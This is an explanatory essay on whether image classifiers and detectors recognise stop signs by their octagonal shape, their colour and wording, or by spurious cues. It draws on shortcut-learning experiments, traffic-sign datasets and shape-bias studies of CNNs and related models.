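# Whether image classifiers recognise stop signs by shape or by spurious pixel statistics

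## Stop signs, classifiers and the question

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Given a photograph of a stop sign, a good classifier returns "stop sign". It may reach that label as a person would, by recognising a red octagon with a word on it. But a program that learned from photographs could also reach the same label from the colour alone, from part of the lettering, or from some regularity in the pixel values that no person would notice.

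A cue here is any property of an image that a person or a model can use to decide the label. The dispute is about which cues classifiers use. This matters in practice because cars with driver assistance read signs by camera. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* that other sensors, such as laser ranging, cannot make up for a misread sign.

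### The cues on the sign and around it

Stop signs are an unusually clear-cut case because official rules fix their appearance. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the national manual on road signs and markings, requires stop signs to be octagonal and reserves that shape for them. The agency's *STOP and YIELD Signs and Plaques* (2009) describes the sign's face as red with a white border and the word STOP in white.

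A stop sign's surroundings follow rules too. The Federal Highway Administration requires the sign to stand on the near side of the intersection, to the right of the approaching driver, and advises against placing it more than 50 feet from the intersecting road. Where every approach has to stop, a small plaque below the sign reads ALL WAY. Because of the placement rules, a photograph of a stop sign will usually contain a pole, a roadside and a junction.

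Some of these cues identify a stop sign more reliably than others. On an American road the outline alone is enough, since no other sign may have it. The word STOP is almost as reliable, although it also appears in longer messages on other signs, such as STOP HERE ON RED. Colour only rules out some signs, because the ALL WAY plaque is also white on red. Position at a junction is weaker still, because yield signs follow the same placement rule. All these cues are conventions that vary from place to place. Japan's stop sign is a red triangle pointing down, and in Quebec the octagon usually reads ARRÊT.

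People also rely on more than the octagon. The manual standardises both colours and shapes so that drivers recognise signs promptly. A driver who sees a stop sign from behind can identify it only by its outline, so the manual advises against mounting another sign on the back that would hide that outline.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with a number for three channels (red, green and blue), usually between 0 and 255. A picture of 15 by 15 pixels is therefore 675 numbers. None of them marks where the sign ends and the sky begins, so a model that uses the sign's outline has to compute it from differences between pixel values.

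For most of the past decade and a half the standard tool has been the convolutional neural network, or CNN. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, describe it as a stack of stages, each with a convolution, a non-linear step and a pooling step. The convolution uses filters, which are small grids of weights. The network lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value x by the weight w above it, and adds up the products and a constant b:

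z = Σ w·x + b

A 3-by-3 filter with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right responds to vertical edges. With b set to zero, its sum is 0 on a patch of even colour and 3 × (200 − 50) = 450 on a patch with values of 50 down the left column and 200 down the right. The network slides the filter across the whole image to map where these edges lie.

The non-linear step usually sets negative values to zero; without some step of this kind, a pile of convolutions would amount to a single one. Pooling then replaces each small block of the map with one number, often the largest, so that a shift of a pixel or two matters less. The filters of the next stage read these maps instead of the raw pixels, and can respond to combinations of edges, such as two that meet at the 135-degree angle of an octagon's corner. After several stages each number depends on a large part of the picture.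 A last layer turns these numbers into one score s for each label, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(label k) = exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_j)

The network learns the edge filter during training, starting from random weights. For each image, the training procedure computes a penalty, −log p(correct label), which is about 0.1 when the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 when it gives it 0.1. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over many thousands of labelled images. The penalty depends on the picture only through the network's scores and has no term for outlines. A network that recognises a stop sign by its colour therefore gets the same penalty as one that recognises it by its corners, if both give the correct label the same probability. Engineers often add a penalty for large weights,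 but that has no term for shape either.

The earliest sign detectors relied on fixed knowledge of a sign's shape or colour, according to *Traffic sign detection for U.S. roads* (Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi, 2014). Researchers could check whether such a program used the octagon by reading its code, but they have to run experiments to find out whether a trained network does.

The main alternative to the CNN is the vision transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced for large-scale classification. It cuts an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches with sides of P pixels, so a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 patches. The model converts each patch into a list of numbers, adds a learned code for the patch's position, and passes everything through layers of self-attention, a calculation that updates each patch's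 numbers with a weighted mix of the numbers from all the patches. These weights do not necessarily show which pixels decided the label. An extra entry, processed alongside the patches, collects the information that the last layer uses to compute the scores.

Each layer of a CNN combines information from small neighbourhoods, so the network has to build up an outline over several layers. A vision transformer can combine opposite corners of an octagon in its first layer, but it starts with almost no built-in information about which patches are neighbours and has to learn the spatial relations from the training images. Both designs can represent an octagon, but the usual training penalty doesn't require either of them to do so.

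### A cropped sign or a whole street

Much of the evidence on stop signs comes from classifiers and detectors, which are easy to confuse. A classifier assigns a label to an image, often one already cropped to the sign. A detector finds the objects in a whole scene and labels each one. Pavlitska and colleagues similarly divide traffic sign recognition into locating the signs and then classifying them.

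Classifying a cropped sign and detecting one in a street scene involve different cues. A tight crop mostly removes the pole and the junction. A classifier that chooses from a list of traffic signs also needs only a cue that separates stop signs from the other signs on the list. A detector can use the context, but it also has to reject shop fronts, brake lights and everything else in the street. It can fail in more ways than a classifier, by missing the sign, finding it but mislabelling it, or reporting a sign where there is none. A result about one kind of model is therefore weak evidence about the other.

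An early detector by Møgelmose and colleagues slid a window of 15 by 15 pixels over the scene in steps of 4 pixels, at many scales, and measured edges and colours inside it. It found 93.6% of stop signs, with 0.09 false alarms per frame. For American speed limit signs, which are plain white rectangles, it found 47.7%, with 1.64 false alarms per frame. The researchers attributed the success with stop signs and yellow warning signs to distinctive shapes and clear colours, and the false alarms for those signs were generally objects that looked somewhat like them. These results are decent evidence that outline and colour together are useful to a machine, but we can't tell from them how much each contributed, because stop signs and speed limit signs differ in both.

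### Four datasets

Two collections of traffic signs recur in this literature. One is LISA, a set of American signs named after a laboratory at the University of California, San Diego. The university's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* lists 47 types of sign and 7,855 annotations on 6,610 video frames. The smallest signs are 6 by 6 pixels, which leaves hardly any room for the four letters of "STOP". Some frames are in greyscale, and Møgelmose and colleagues counted only 3,156 annotations on colour images, so about 60% of the annotated signs appear without colour. A model trained on the full collection would do badly if it used only colour.

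GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, is larger, with 51,840 images in 43 classes. Each image shows one sign with a margin of about 10% around it. The companion benchmark for detectors has 900 images, each containing zero to six signs, according to the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*.

Stallkamp and colleagues took the GTSRB images from about ten hours of daytime video, with 30 pictures of each physical sign. They kept all the pictures of one sign in the same part of the data so that a classifier couldn't gain accuracy on the test by matching a particular dent in a sign or tree behind it. But the training and test images still come from the same camera and the same few months, so a quirk of that footage could help on both. CNNs labelled more of the test images correctly than the human participants did, but their accuracy doesn't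 show how they recognised the signs.

COCO is a general collection of images of everyday objects in their natural surroundings, and people use it mainly to train detectors. Its makers picked 91 categories from 272 candidates, according to *Microsoft COCO* (2014). The version in common use has 80, including "stop sign", and *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives its size as 330,000 images with 1.5 million labelled objects. The class list reprinted in *Background-Foreground Segmentation for Interior Sensing in Automotive Industry* (2021) puts stop signs alongside traffic lights, fire hydrants, parking meters and benches, and includes no other road sign. So if a yield sign appears, a COCO detector only has to leave it unlabelled, without identifying it as a different kind of sign.

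Much of the research on shape and texture uses models trained on ImageNet, which in its usual form has 1,000 classes and 1.3 million images. ImageNet has a general class for street signs but none for stop signs, so any conclusion about stop signs has to be inferred from results on other objects. That inference is less certain because a stop sign is a flat, man-made object with an even surface and a printed word, rather unlike the animals that make up much of ImageNet.

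### The argument in four steps

The case against taking a correct label at face value has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Training rewards any cue that predicts the label.
2. Cues other than shape predict the label.
3. Experiments find that trained models use such cues.
4. Therefore a correct label does not show that the model recognises the object as people do.

Premise 1 follows from the penalty described above, but it covers only what training permits, not which of several good cues a network ends up using. Premise 2 is plainly true of stop signs, which can be identified by their red colour and the word "STOP" as well as by their shape. These two premises are enough to establish that a network could reach the correct label in more than one way. A defender of the classifiers could accept this and reply that, in practice, networks happen to settle on the cues people use.

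Premise 3 is meant to block the reply, and it is the premise that needs experiments. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* reports on classifiers that relied on surface pattern when it conflicted with outline. Other researchers have made classifiers misread stop signs by putting stickers on the signs. A wider literature covers shortcuts, which are rules that work on familiar data but fail when conditions change. It is hard to tell how far such results apply to an ordinary stop sign.

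The conclusion is also modest, and does not imply that classifiers ignore shape or are usually wrong. Recognising a stop sign "as people do" does not mean recognising it by shape alone, since people also use the colour and the word. The manual prescribes red for the sign, so if a model relied on red, it would be a mistake to call that cue spurious merely because it is not the outline.

For a related reason, shape and pixel statistics are not mutually exclusive. A model detects shape only from pixels, using edge filters like the one above, and the line between an outline and a pattern depends partly on scale. "You can think of texture as shape at a fine scale," the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte told Quanta Magazine. It is more useful to ask which arrangements of pixels a model responds to, over how large an area, and what happens to the label when they change.

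A model can also use several cues at once. Suppose a classifier adds 2 points to its stop-sign score for an octagonal outline, 2 for red and 2 for the word "STOP", and the best rival label always scores 3. An ordinary stop sign scores 6. A blue one scores 4 and keeps its label, so someone who ran only that test might conclude that colour played no part, even though it supplied a third of the original score. If the word is removed as well, the score drops to 2 and the label changes, although the octagon is intact.

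## Spurious features and shortcuts

The octagonal shape, the red colour and the word "STOP" are all properties of the sign itself. Training could also lead a classifier to rely on the pole behind the sign, or on a flaw in the camera that took most of the stop-sign pictures. Researchers call such a cue a spurious feature and often call reliance on it a shortcut. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, note that the literature uses the two terms almost interchangeably. The distinction is useful because images can contain a spurious feature that the model does not rely on.

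A spurious feature is a property that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what defines the object. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training images and on new images from the same source, but fails on images that differ systematically from these, where the rule its designers intended would still work. This distinguishes shortcuts from overfitted rules, which fit the training images but fail on new ones from the same source, and from rules that fail even on the training images.

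Their toy example is a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement and fell to guessing once the researchers changed the positions, so it had learned where the objects were and not what they looked like. A rule that counted white pixels would have passed the ordinary test too, since the moons were smaller than the stars. (The design of a convolutional network would have ruled out the position shortcut, though not the pixel count.)

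A dataset can contain a spurious feature that a model never uses. If every stop sign in the training set stands on a pole, the pole predicts the label, but a classifier may not use it. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, therefore looks first for attributes that correlate with the label and then tests which ones the trained model relies on. A model can also take a shortcut without any spurious feature. The rule "if it is red, it is a stop sign" uses a real property of the sign, but it fails on a greyscale frame and on the red ALL WAY plaque.

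### Which cues on a stop sign are spurious?

The difficulty lies in the phrase "part of what makes the object that object", on which researchers do not agree. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and recorded why each one objected to spurious correlations. The most common reason, in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation fails on new data. Another 36% objected that it is irrelevant to the task, 28% that it does harm, and 18% that a person would not use it. Only 4% relied on a causal definition, which is the standard one in statistics. (A paper could give more than one reason.)

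On the causal definition, a correlation is spurious if changing one of the two things would not change the other. A cue for stop signs is therefore spurious if altering it alone would not change the correct label. A stop sign taken off its pole is still a stop sign, so the pole is a spurious cue. A camera artefact, such as a dead pixel, is spurious for the same reason. A dead pixel that appears in every image does not help predict the label, but if a camera with a dead pixel took most of the stop-sign photos and a camera without one took most of the photos of other signs, the pixel would predict the label quite well.

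Whether the cues on the sign's face are spurious depends on how strict the definition is. *Probing the Probes* (2025) counts a feature as spurious if it predicts a concept but is not causally necessary for it. Stop signs in Japan are not octagonal, those in Quebec usually lack the word STOP, and one painted blue is arguably still a stop sign. Read literally, this definition makes the shape, wording and colour all spurious, which is too broad. *DDB* (2025) uses a milder definition, in which core features causally determine the correct label and spurious ones correlate with it mainly because of peculiarities of the dataset. The octagon, the red and the word are then core features, at least under American rules. The pole fits neither group, because it accompanies stop signs on real roads and not only in the dataset.

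Definitions differ even on whether a spurious feature must predict the label. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label, presumably meaning outside the training data.

A second approach is to decide which cues a model ought to use. Bell and Wang argue that this usually depends on the developer's intentions and not on the data, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". The objection that the rule is subjective is fair for cows, which have no prescribed appearance, but weaker for stop signs, because the manual prescribes their face. Appeals to human vision are less decisive, because people use context too. Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognise objects faster in expected surroundings, but make far fewer mistakes than networks when those surroundings are missing.

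The third criterion is stability, or whether the cue still predicts the label when conditions change. Bell and Wang's objection is that no correlation survives every possible change, and that researchers rarely specify which changes they have in mind. The choice matters a good deal for stop signs:

| Cue | Part of the sign under the US manual | Predicts the label on other American roads | Predicts the label abroad | People use it |
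|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octagon | Yes | Yes | Not in Japan | Yes |
| Red | Yes | Yes, though other signs are red too | Yes, in Japan and Quebec | Yes |
| The word STOP | Yes | Yes, with a few exceptions | Usually not in Quebec | Yes |
| Pole behind the sign | No | Usually | Usually | As a hint |
| Camera artefact | No | Only with the same camera | Only with the same camera | No |

On American roads, the octagon is the best single cue for recognising a stop sign. Across national borders, red is a more stable cue than the octagon, though it rules out fewer signs. The pole supporting the sign is about as stable a cue as the word on it, which is a good reason not to judge cues by stability alone.

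A cue can be spurious even if the law requires it to be present. The law fixes a stop sign's position at the junction as well as its face, so a classifier could use that position as a cue, and on a properly signed road the cue would rarely be missing. But the position is not part of the sign, since a stop sign in a warehouse is still a stop sign.

### Why training leaves the choice open

Suppose a training set contains ordinary American stop signs and other objects that are not octagonal, not red and not marked STOP. Four rules then classify every training image correctly: "it is an octagon", "it is red", "it says STOP", and "at least two of these are true". They also have the same error on new photographs from the same source. Bell and Wang note more generally that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly.

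Real datasets include some images that separate colour, the word and the octagonal shape. A classifier that used only colour would fail on the greyscale frames in LISA and on red signs of other types. One that had to read the word would fail on signs of 6 by 6 pixels. The octagon, however, distinguishes stop signs from all other American signs. Images that separate the cues affect training only if they are common enough, and they only rule out relying on a single cue. A classifier that relied mostly on red and a little on the word and the shape could still classify every image correctly.

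Something other than the error rate therefore has to settle how much each cue counts. A small linear model is enough to see how this can happen. Let the octagon and the word each have a strength of 1 and red a strength of 2, where strength is the size of the number that reaches the scoring step when the cue is present. (Red might be stronger simply because it covers more pixels.) An absent cue counts as 0. The score of a complete stop sign is

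score = 1·w₁ + 1·w₂ + 2·w₃

with w₁ the weight on the octagon, w₂ the weight on the word and w₃ the weight on red. Suppose the score has to equal 1. The octagon can do this by itself with weights of (1, 0, 0), whose squares add up to 1. Red can do it with (0, 0, 1/2), for a sum of 1/4. The smallest possible sum is 1/6, from the weights (1/6, 1/6, 1/3). Multiplying each weight by its cue's strength gives contributions of 1/6 from the octagon, 1/6 from the word and 2/3 from red.

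Each cue contributes in proportion to the square of its strength, so red, which is twice as strong as the octagon, counts four times as much. Red is no more valid a cue, since all three predict the label perfectly in this training set. The difference in weight matters only when an image contains some of the cues but not others. If the model labels any image scoring above 1/2 as a stop sign, it misses a greyscale sign with a perfect octagon and a legible word (1/3) and accepts a plain red panel (2/3).

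The assumption that training favours small weights is justified even when there is no penalty for large ones. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that when a linear rule can separate the classes perfectly, ordinary training moves towards the rule with the smallest weights that puts every training example on the correct side by at least a fixed margin.

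The researchers then gave a linear model a harder task. One feature always matched the label, and another was ten times as strong but matched it only 90% of the time. The other 298 inputs were random noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model labelled all of them correctly. But its accuracy fell below 40%, worse than chance, on test data where the strong feature matched the label only 10% of the time, although the weaker feature still matched every label. The model had used the strong feature for most of the training examples and memorised the noise in the rest. A model can therefore rely on a strong feature even when a weaker one predicts the label more accurately.

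How far this applies to other models is less clear. Hermann and colleagues varied how well a cue predicted the label separately from how easily a model could extract it. They found that linear models showed little bias towards the easier cue, while networks with even one non-linear layer showed a clear bias, which grew with depth. The result for linear models appears to conflict with Puli and colleagues' findings, probably because Hermann and colleagues used overlapping classes. No rule could classify their data perfectly, so the training loss determined the best weights. Stop signs are closer to the case where several rules fit perfectly and the preference for small weights chooses between them. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that a preference for shortcuts persisted even when they controlled the margin, so small weights can't be the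 whole explanation.

Hermann and colleagues also tested an 18-layer CNN on pictures of a circle and a square, each with a colour that predicted the label. The network relied too heavily on the larger shape. When the circle was four times as large by their measure, the network did this even though the circle's colour was the poorer predictor. A stop sign's red face covers far more pixels than its outline, which gives some reason to expect a classifier to favour red. This is only a guess about real signs, because the test images contained nothing like an octagon or a word.

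### Planting a cue

A more direct test of whether CNNs favour shape is to add a cue unrelated to shape and see whether they use it. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, did this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 6,000 images each. They enlarged the images to 224 by 224 pixels and added one of three cues. Two were noise patterns whose statistics depended on the class, and the third was a single pixel whose approximate position and colour depended on the class. The objects remained visible, so a network could have learned to recognise them by shape.

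The researchers trained two standard CNNs, of 16 and 101 layers, and tested each in three conditions. Accuracy was nearly perfect with the planted cue in place as in training. It fell to near chance (10% for ten classes) when the cue was removed, although the larger network did somewhat better than that in the pixel experiment. When the cues were swapped, so that an image of one class carried the pixel or noise of another, accuracy fell to chance or below for the pixel and for one of the noise patterns. Guessing would still be right about one time in ten, so accuracy below chance shows that the networks were systematically giving the label that went with the planted cue.

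*The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2019) reports an earlier version of the experiment with even starker results. Every image in a class had exactly the same pixel or noise pattern. Accuracy was nearly perfect when test images had their own class's pattern, zero when they had another class's pattern, and at chance when they had none.

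The networks relied on the pixel even when they also learned to recognise objects without it. In one of the 2020 experiments, the 16-layer network reached nearly 90% accuracy on unaltered images before it was trained on images with the pixel. Afterwards it scored 0% when the pixel was swapped and close to chance when the pixel was missing. In another experiment, only three of the ten classes had a pixel. The network reached nearly 90% accuracy on the other seven classes, but depended entirely on the pixel for those three.

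Unlike CNNs, people often keep using shape when another cue is more reliable, but they do so less when that cue is the colour of the whole object. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught 25 volunteers per experiment to sort artificial objects into five categories using clearly visible cues. Overall shape gave the right answer in 80% of the training trials, while another cue, such as the colour of one segment, gave it every time. The volunteers kept to shape and were at chance when only the better cue was available, whereas CNNs switched to the better cue. But when the other cue was the colour of the whole object, 18 of the 25 volunteers relied on colour, and 13 of 25 did so even when shape and colour were equally good predictors. A stop sign's red is much more like whole-object colour than the colour of one segment, so relying on it would not make a classifier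 very different from people.

### Are planted cues too perfect?

The obvious objection is that no natural photograph contains anything like the planted pixel. The pixel was present in every training image of its class and predicted the class better than the objects did, since the same network reached only about 90% accuracy on unaltered images. A system that uses the best available predictor would rely on the pixel, so we learn little from this result about how it classifies ordinary pictures.

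Both early studies had already addressed this. Malhotra and Bowers let the cues vary from image to image within a class, and the results for the single pixel hardly changed. In the 2020 paper, the researchers put the pixel in only some of the training images and tested the network on images without it. When 90% of the training images had the pixel, accuracy on clean images was about 70%, compared with about 90% for a network that had never seen the pixel. When 70% of them had it, accuracy was still lower than that of the network that had never seen it. Penalising large weights, which engineers do to get more general solutions, made the network worse on clean images, as the linear example suggests it would.

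This answers part of the objection. An imperfect cue can still do damage, but reliance on it fell as it became less predictive, so a weak artefact should have a weak effect. The researchers also argue that well-known datasets contain their own biases and that similar cues "may well be present" in them, but experiments with planted cues can't confirm that conjecture.

The objection applies to some stop-sign cues more than others. A dead pixel would help a classifier much less than the planted pixel did in CIFAR-10, because the octagon already identifies the sign perfectly and covers far more of the image. In GTSRB, whose images all come from one camera, a dead pixel would not help at all. But regulations have made the octagon, the red and the word about as consistent as a planted cue. If a network can rely on one near-perfect predictor and ignore the rest of the image, it could plausibly rely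 on just one of these three.

### Shortcuts in ordinary data

Finding shortcuts that nobody planted answers the objection better. Backgrounds are the most familiar example. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and one that captioned an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Both errors can arise even with a well-made dataset, because cows and sheep spend most of their time on grass. For a stop sign, the equivalent background is the roadside and the junction, which would matter mainly to detectors.

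The closest real counterpart to a camera artefact comes from medicine. A network that appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals it had not seen. According to Geirhos and colleagues, it had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token that staff place at the edge of the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so the hospital predicted the diagnosis fairly well. Bell and Wang recount that the researchers noticed the token by looking at heat maps of the network's activity. A traffic sign dataset could have the same weakness. LISA mixes colour and greyscale footage, so if stop signs were more common in one than in the other, the absence of colour would help to predict the label.

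Marks that people add to photographs can act in the same way. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues reported a classifier that relied on a copyright tag. According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), they attributed such failures to how the field measures performance. If the test images carry the same tags as the training images, a high score is no evidence that the model recognised the object.

These cases show that unplanted shortcuts exist, but not how common they are. The most useful recent measurements are of vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, rather than of classifiers. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) began with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, of which OpenAI's GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. They asked GPT-4o which of these errors a spurious correlation could explain. It proposed 1,717, of which human reviewers accepted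 194. In one typical error, GPT-4o answered that it was raining because somebody was holding an umbrella, despite visible sunshine.

That is less than 2% of the errors, but probably an underestimate, because GPT-4o did the first round of screening and may have missed many cases. The count also excludes questions that the model answered *correctly* using a shortcut, which could be far more numerous. For example, a detector that used the junction to find stop signs would mostly be right on ordinary roads.

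Yang and colleagues narrowed the 194 cases to 124 by generating images with and without the misleading cue and keeping the cases where the cue made a large difference to at least one model. They then tested fifteen models. The best scored 37.9% on the original 124 questions, below the 40.7% expected from guessing, while scores on ordinary questions ranged from 64% to 85%. The 37.9% result sounds worse than it is, because the researchers had selected questions that GPT-4o failed. On the newly generated images, which are a somewhat fairer test, the best model scored 51%. All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

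*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct measurement. The researchers showed a model images that contained an object's usual context but not the object, sometimes because they had painted it out. The unmodified model, apparently the small open model LLaVA-1.6-7B, reported the missing object in 56% to 65% of cases. After training designed to remove such associations, the rate was between 12% and 23%. The images were controlled test cases, so these rates do not measure how often the model makes the mistake on everyday photographs. One could run the same test for stop signs by painting the sign out of street scenes, leaving the pole and the junction, and counting how often a detector still reported a sign.

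## What counts as shape

The experiments with planted pixels tested shape against cues clearly unrelated to it, so the researchers did not have to define shape. The word has at least three meanings that matter for a stop sign. It can mean the outline, which is a regular octagon. It can mean local shape, which is the short edges, corners and parts, wherever they lie in the picture. A stop sign has eight straight edges, eight 135-degree corners and the strokes of four letters. Shape can also mean the arrangement of these parts, such as the order of the letters or the even spacing of the corners around the sign. The outline and the arrangement together make up global shape.

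Altering a sign can change one of these and leave the others alone:

| Altered sign | Outline | Local edges and parts | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octagon with no word | Kept | Corners kept, letters lost | Corners in place |
| Eight loose corners scattered over the picture | Lost | Corners kept, letters lost | Lost |
| Octagonal sign reading POTS | Kept | Kept | Letters out of order |
| Octagon with a finely serrated edge | Kept overall | Edges and corners changed | Kept |

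A model can respond to local shape without responding to arrangement, because the two need different calculations. Suppose a model examines N small patches of a picture separately, gives each one a number e for how strongly it suggests a stop sign, and takes the average:

score = (1/N) Σ e(patch)

If there are 100 patches, and the eight that contain a corner each get 5 and the rest get 0, the score is 40/100 = 0.4. Scattering the corners leaves the score at 0.4, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A picture with sixteen loose corners would score 0.8, twice the real sign's score.

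To detect how a sign's parts are arranged, a model needs a step in which the effect of one part depends on where the others are. CNNs and vision transformers can both do this, although the training penalty doesn't require it.

A model can also pick up a rough outline without the corners. The corners of an octagon are only about 8% further from its centre than the middles of its sides. On the smallest signs in the LISA collection, which are 6 pixels across, the difference is a quarter of a pixel, so the octagon is practically a circle.

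### Matching objects by shape

People give shape a lot of weight when they name things. The classic evidence comes from Landau, Smith and Jones (1988), who studied how children extend a new word. In these experiments, the researcher shows a child an object, gives it an unfamiliar name and asks whether the name applies to other objects. People tend to extend the name to objects of similar shape rather than similar colour, texture or size (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*). The tendency is stronger in older children than in younger ones, and strongest in adults.

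Ritter and colleagues adapted the experiment for Inception, a CNN trained on ImageNet. Each trial used three pictures: a test object, an object that matched its shape but not its colour, and an object that matched its colour but not its shape. In one trial, the test object was a silver tuning fork and the alternatives were a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo. The researchers checked which alternative was closer to the test object in the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final scores.

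The shape match was closer in 68% of trials with photographs that psychologists had used in earlier studies, and in 97% of trials with pictures from the web. A network with no preference would score 50%. The lower figure also depends partly on the network's random starting weights. When Ritter and colleagues trained fifteen copies that differed only in those weights, the average on the psychologists' photographs was 63%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The copies had almost identical accuracy on ImageNet, so accuracy could not be used to tell which ones had a stronger preference for shape.

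*Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) found that networks trained on ordinary photographs became sensitive to small variations in shape. The networks correctly classified about 40% of objects shown only as black silhouettes.

These findings are good evidence against the claim that ImageNet networks ignore shape. The tuning-fork experiment is particularly relevant to stop signs because it sets shape against colour, and a network that grouped objects mainly by colour would have failed it. But the experiment can't show whether the network used overall shape or only local parts. The black tuning fork has the same prongs, narrow gap and outline as the silver one, so a model that used only local parts would make the same choice. Baker, Lu and colleagues made this objection to the earlier evidence in general in *Deep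 convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), and designed experiments to separate local from global shape.

### Silhouettes, scrambled parts and serrated edges

Baker and colleagues tested two CNNs trained on ImageNet, AlexNet and VGG-19. They first showed VGG-19 forty silhouettes, each filled with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. The network's first choice matched the shape for 5 of them and the surface for 4, so it usually matched neither. People named the shapes easily in pilot tests.

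The averages combine very different results for man-made objects and animals. VGG-19 gave the shape's label a higher probability than the surface's label for 14 of the 20 man-made objects, but for only 3 of the 20 animals. The researchers suggest that man-made objects more often have a distinctive local part, like the claw of a hammer, whereas animals differ more in their overall proportions. A stop sign, with its straight edges and identical corners, is an extreme example of a man-made object.

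They then tested images without the misleading surfaces. Neither network's first choice was correct for any of 20 glass figurines or 40 outline drawings. The networks did much better on 40 black silhouettes, where VGG-19 had the correct label among its top five for 20 and AlexNet for 15. They may have done worse on outline drawings because nothing in their design distinguishes an object's boundary from other edges. Wrong answers such as "hook" and "safety pin" suggest that the networks sometimes treated the drawn line itself as a thin object.

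Changing a silhouette's colour could also change VGG-19's answer, even though the outline stayed the same and was the only thing in the picture that identified the object. The correct label was in the network's top five for 20 of the black silhouettes, but for only 9 of the red ones and 7 of the white-on-black ones. When the cannon was red, "fire engine" appeared in the top five.

The most direct test used six silhouettes that VGG-19 had labelled correctly: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. The researchers cut each one up and rearranged the parts, which kept most of the local edges but destroyed the global shape. The network still ranked the correct label in its top five for all but the shirt, for which the top five included "sweatshirt". Ten students named 23% of the scrambled figures correctly after seeing them for one second, and 37% with unlimited viewing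 time.

In the reverse test, the researchers kept the overall outline of the same six objects but gave it a sawtooth edge. The network's top five labels no longer included the correct one for any of the six, while another ten students named 92% of the figures after one second and 97% with unlimited time.

Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks had access to local shape but not to global shape. The evidence supports the first claim well, but the second is a strong claim to base largely on six images and one network. VGG-19 gave the correct label about 2.3 times as much probability on the intact figures as on the scrambled ones. This difference could have arisen because the network was sensitive to the arrangement of the pieces, or because the cuts damaged some local features, as the researchers acknowledge they must have.

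The sawtooth result also has more than one possible explanation, because the teeth introduced a new cue. Several of the network's wrong answers were curly-haired dogs such as poodles, so perhaps the network did detect the global shape but the fur-like edge outweighed it. The researchers warn of what they call "the latency problem", in which a network may be able to use a cue that other cues overshadow.

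Later experiments reduced this problem by training networks on simple figures without misleading surfaces. Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023), in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, describe earlier work in which they trained networks to tell squares from circles. They then tested the networks on squares with sides made of small curved pieces and circles made of small corners. The networks consistently classed the squares as circles and the circles as squares. This held for AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, so the earlier result was not specific to one network.

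The 2023 paper also trained networks to report whether a polygon with a dot inside had more sides than a second polygon. When training could adjust all their weights, the networks learned to do this for polygons with three to five sides, but they performed at chance on new polygons with six to ten. People learned the rule from a few examples and easily applied it to the new polygons. An octagon falls within the range where the networks failed. A stop-sign classifier has been trained on thousands of octagons and doesn't need to count sides, but the result makes it less likely that the classifier represents an octagon as a figure with eight sides.

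### Recognising objects from loose patches

The averaging formula above describes BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They modified ResNet-50 so that each of its final outputs depended on only a small square of the image. A BagNet computes evidence for all 1,000 ImageNet labels from each square, averages it across the squares without any information about their positions, and chooses the label with the highest average.

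BagNets still classify ImageNet images fairly well. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) report that BagNets' first choice is correct 41.4% of the time with patches 9 pixels wide, 55.1% with 17-pixel patches and 61.3% with 33-pixel patches, compared with 76.4% for an ordinary vision transformer. The correct label was among the top five for 80.5% of images with 17-pixel patches, about the same as AlexNet, and for 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. A 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of a standard 224 by 224 image.

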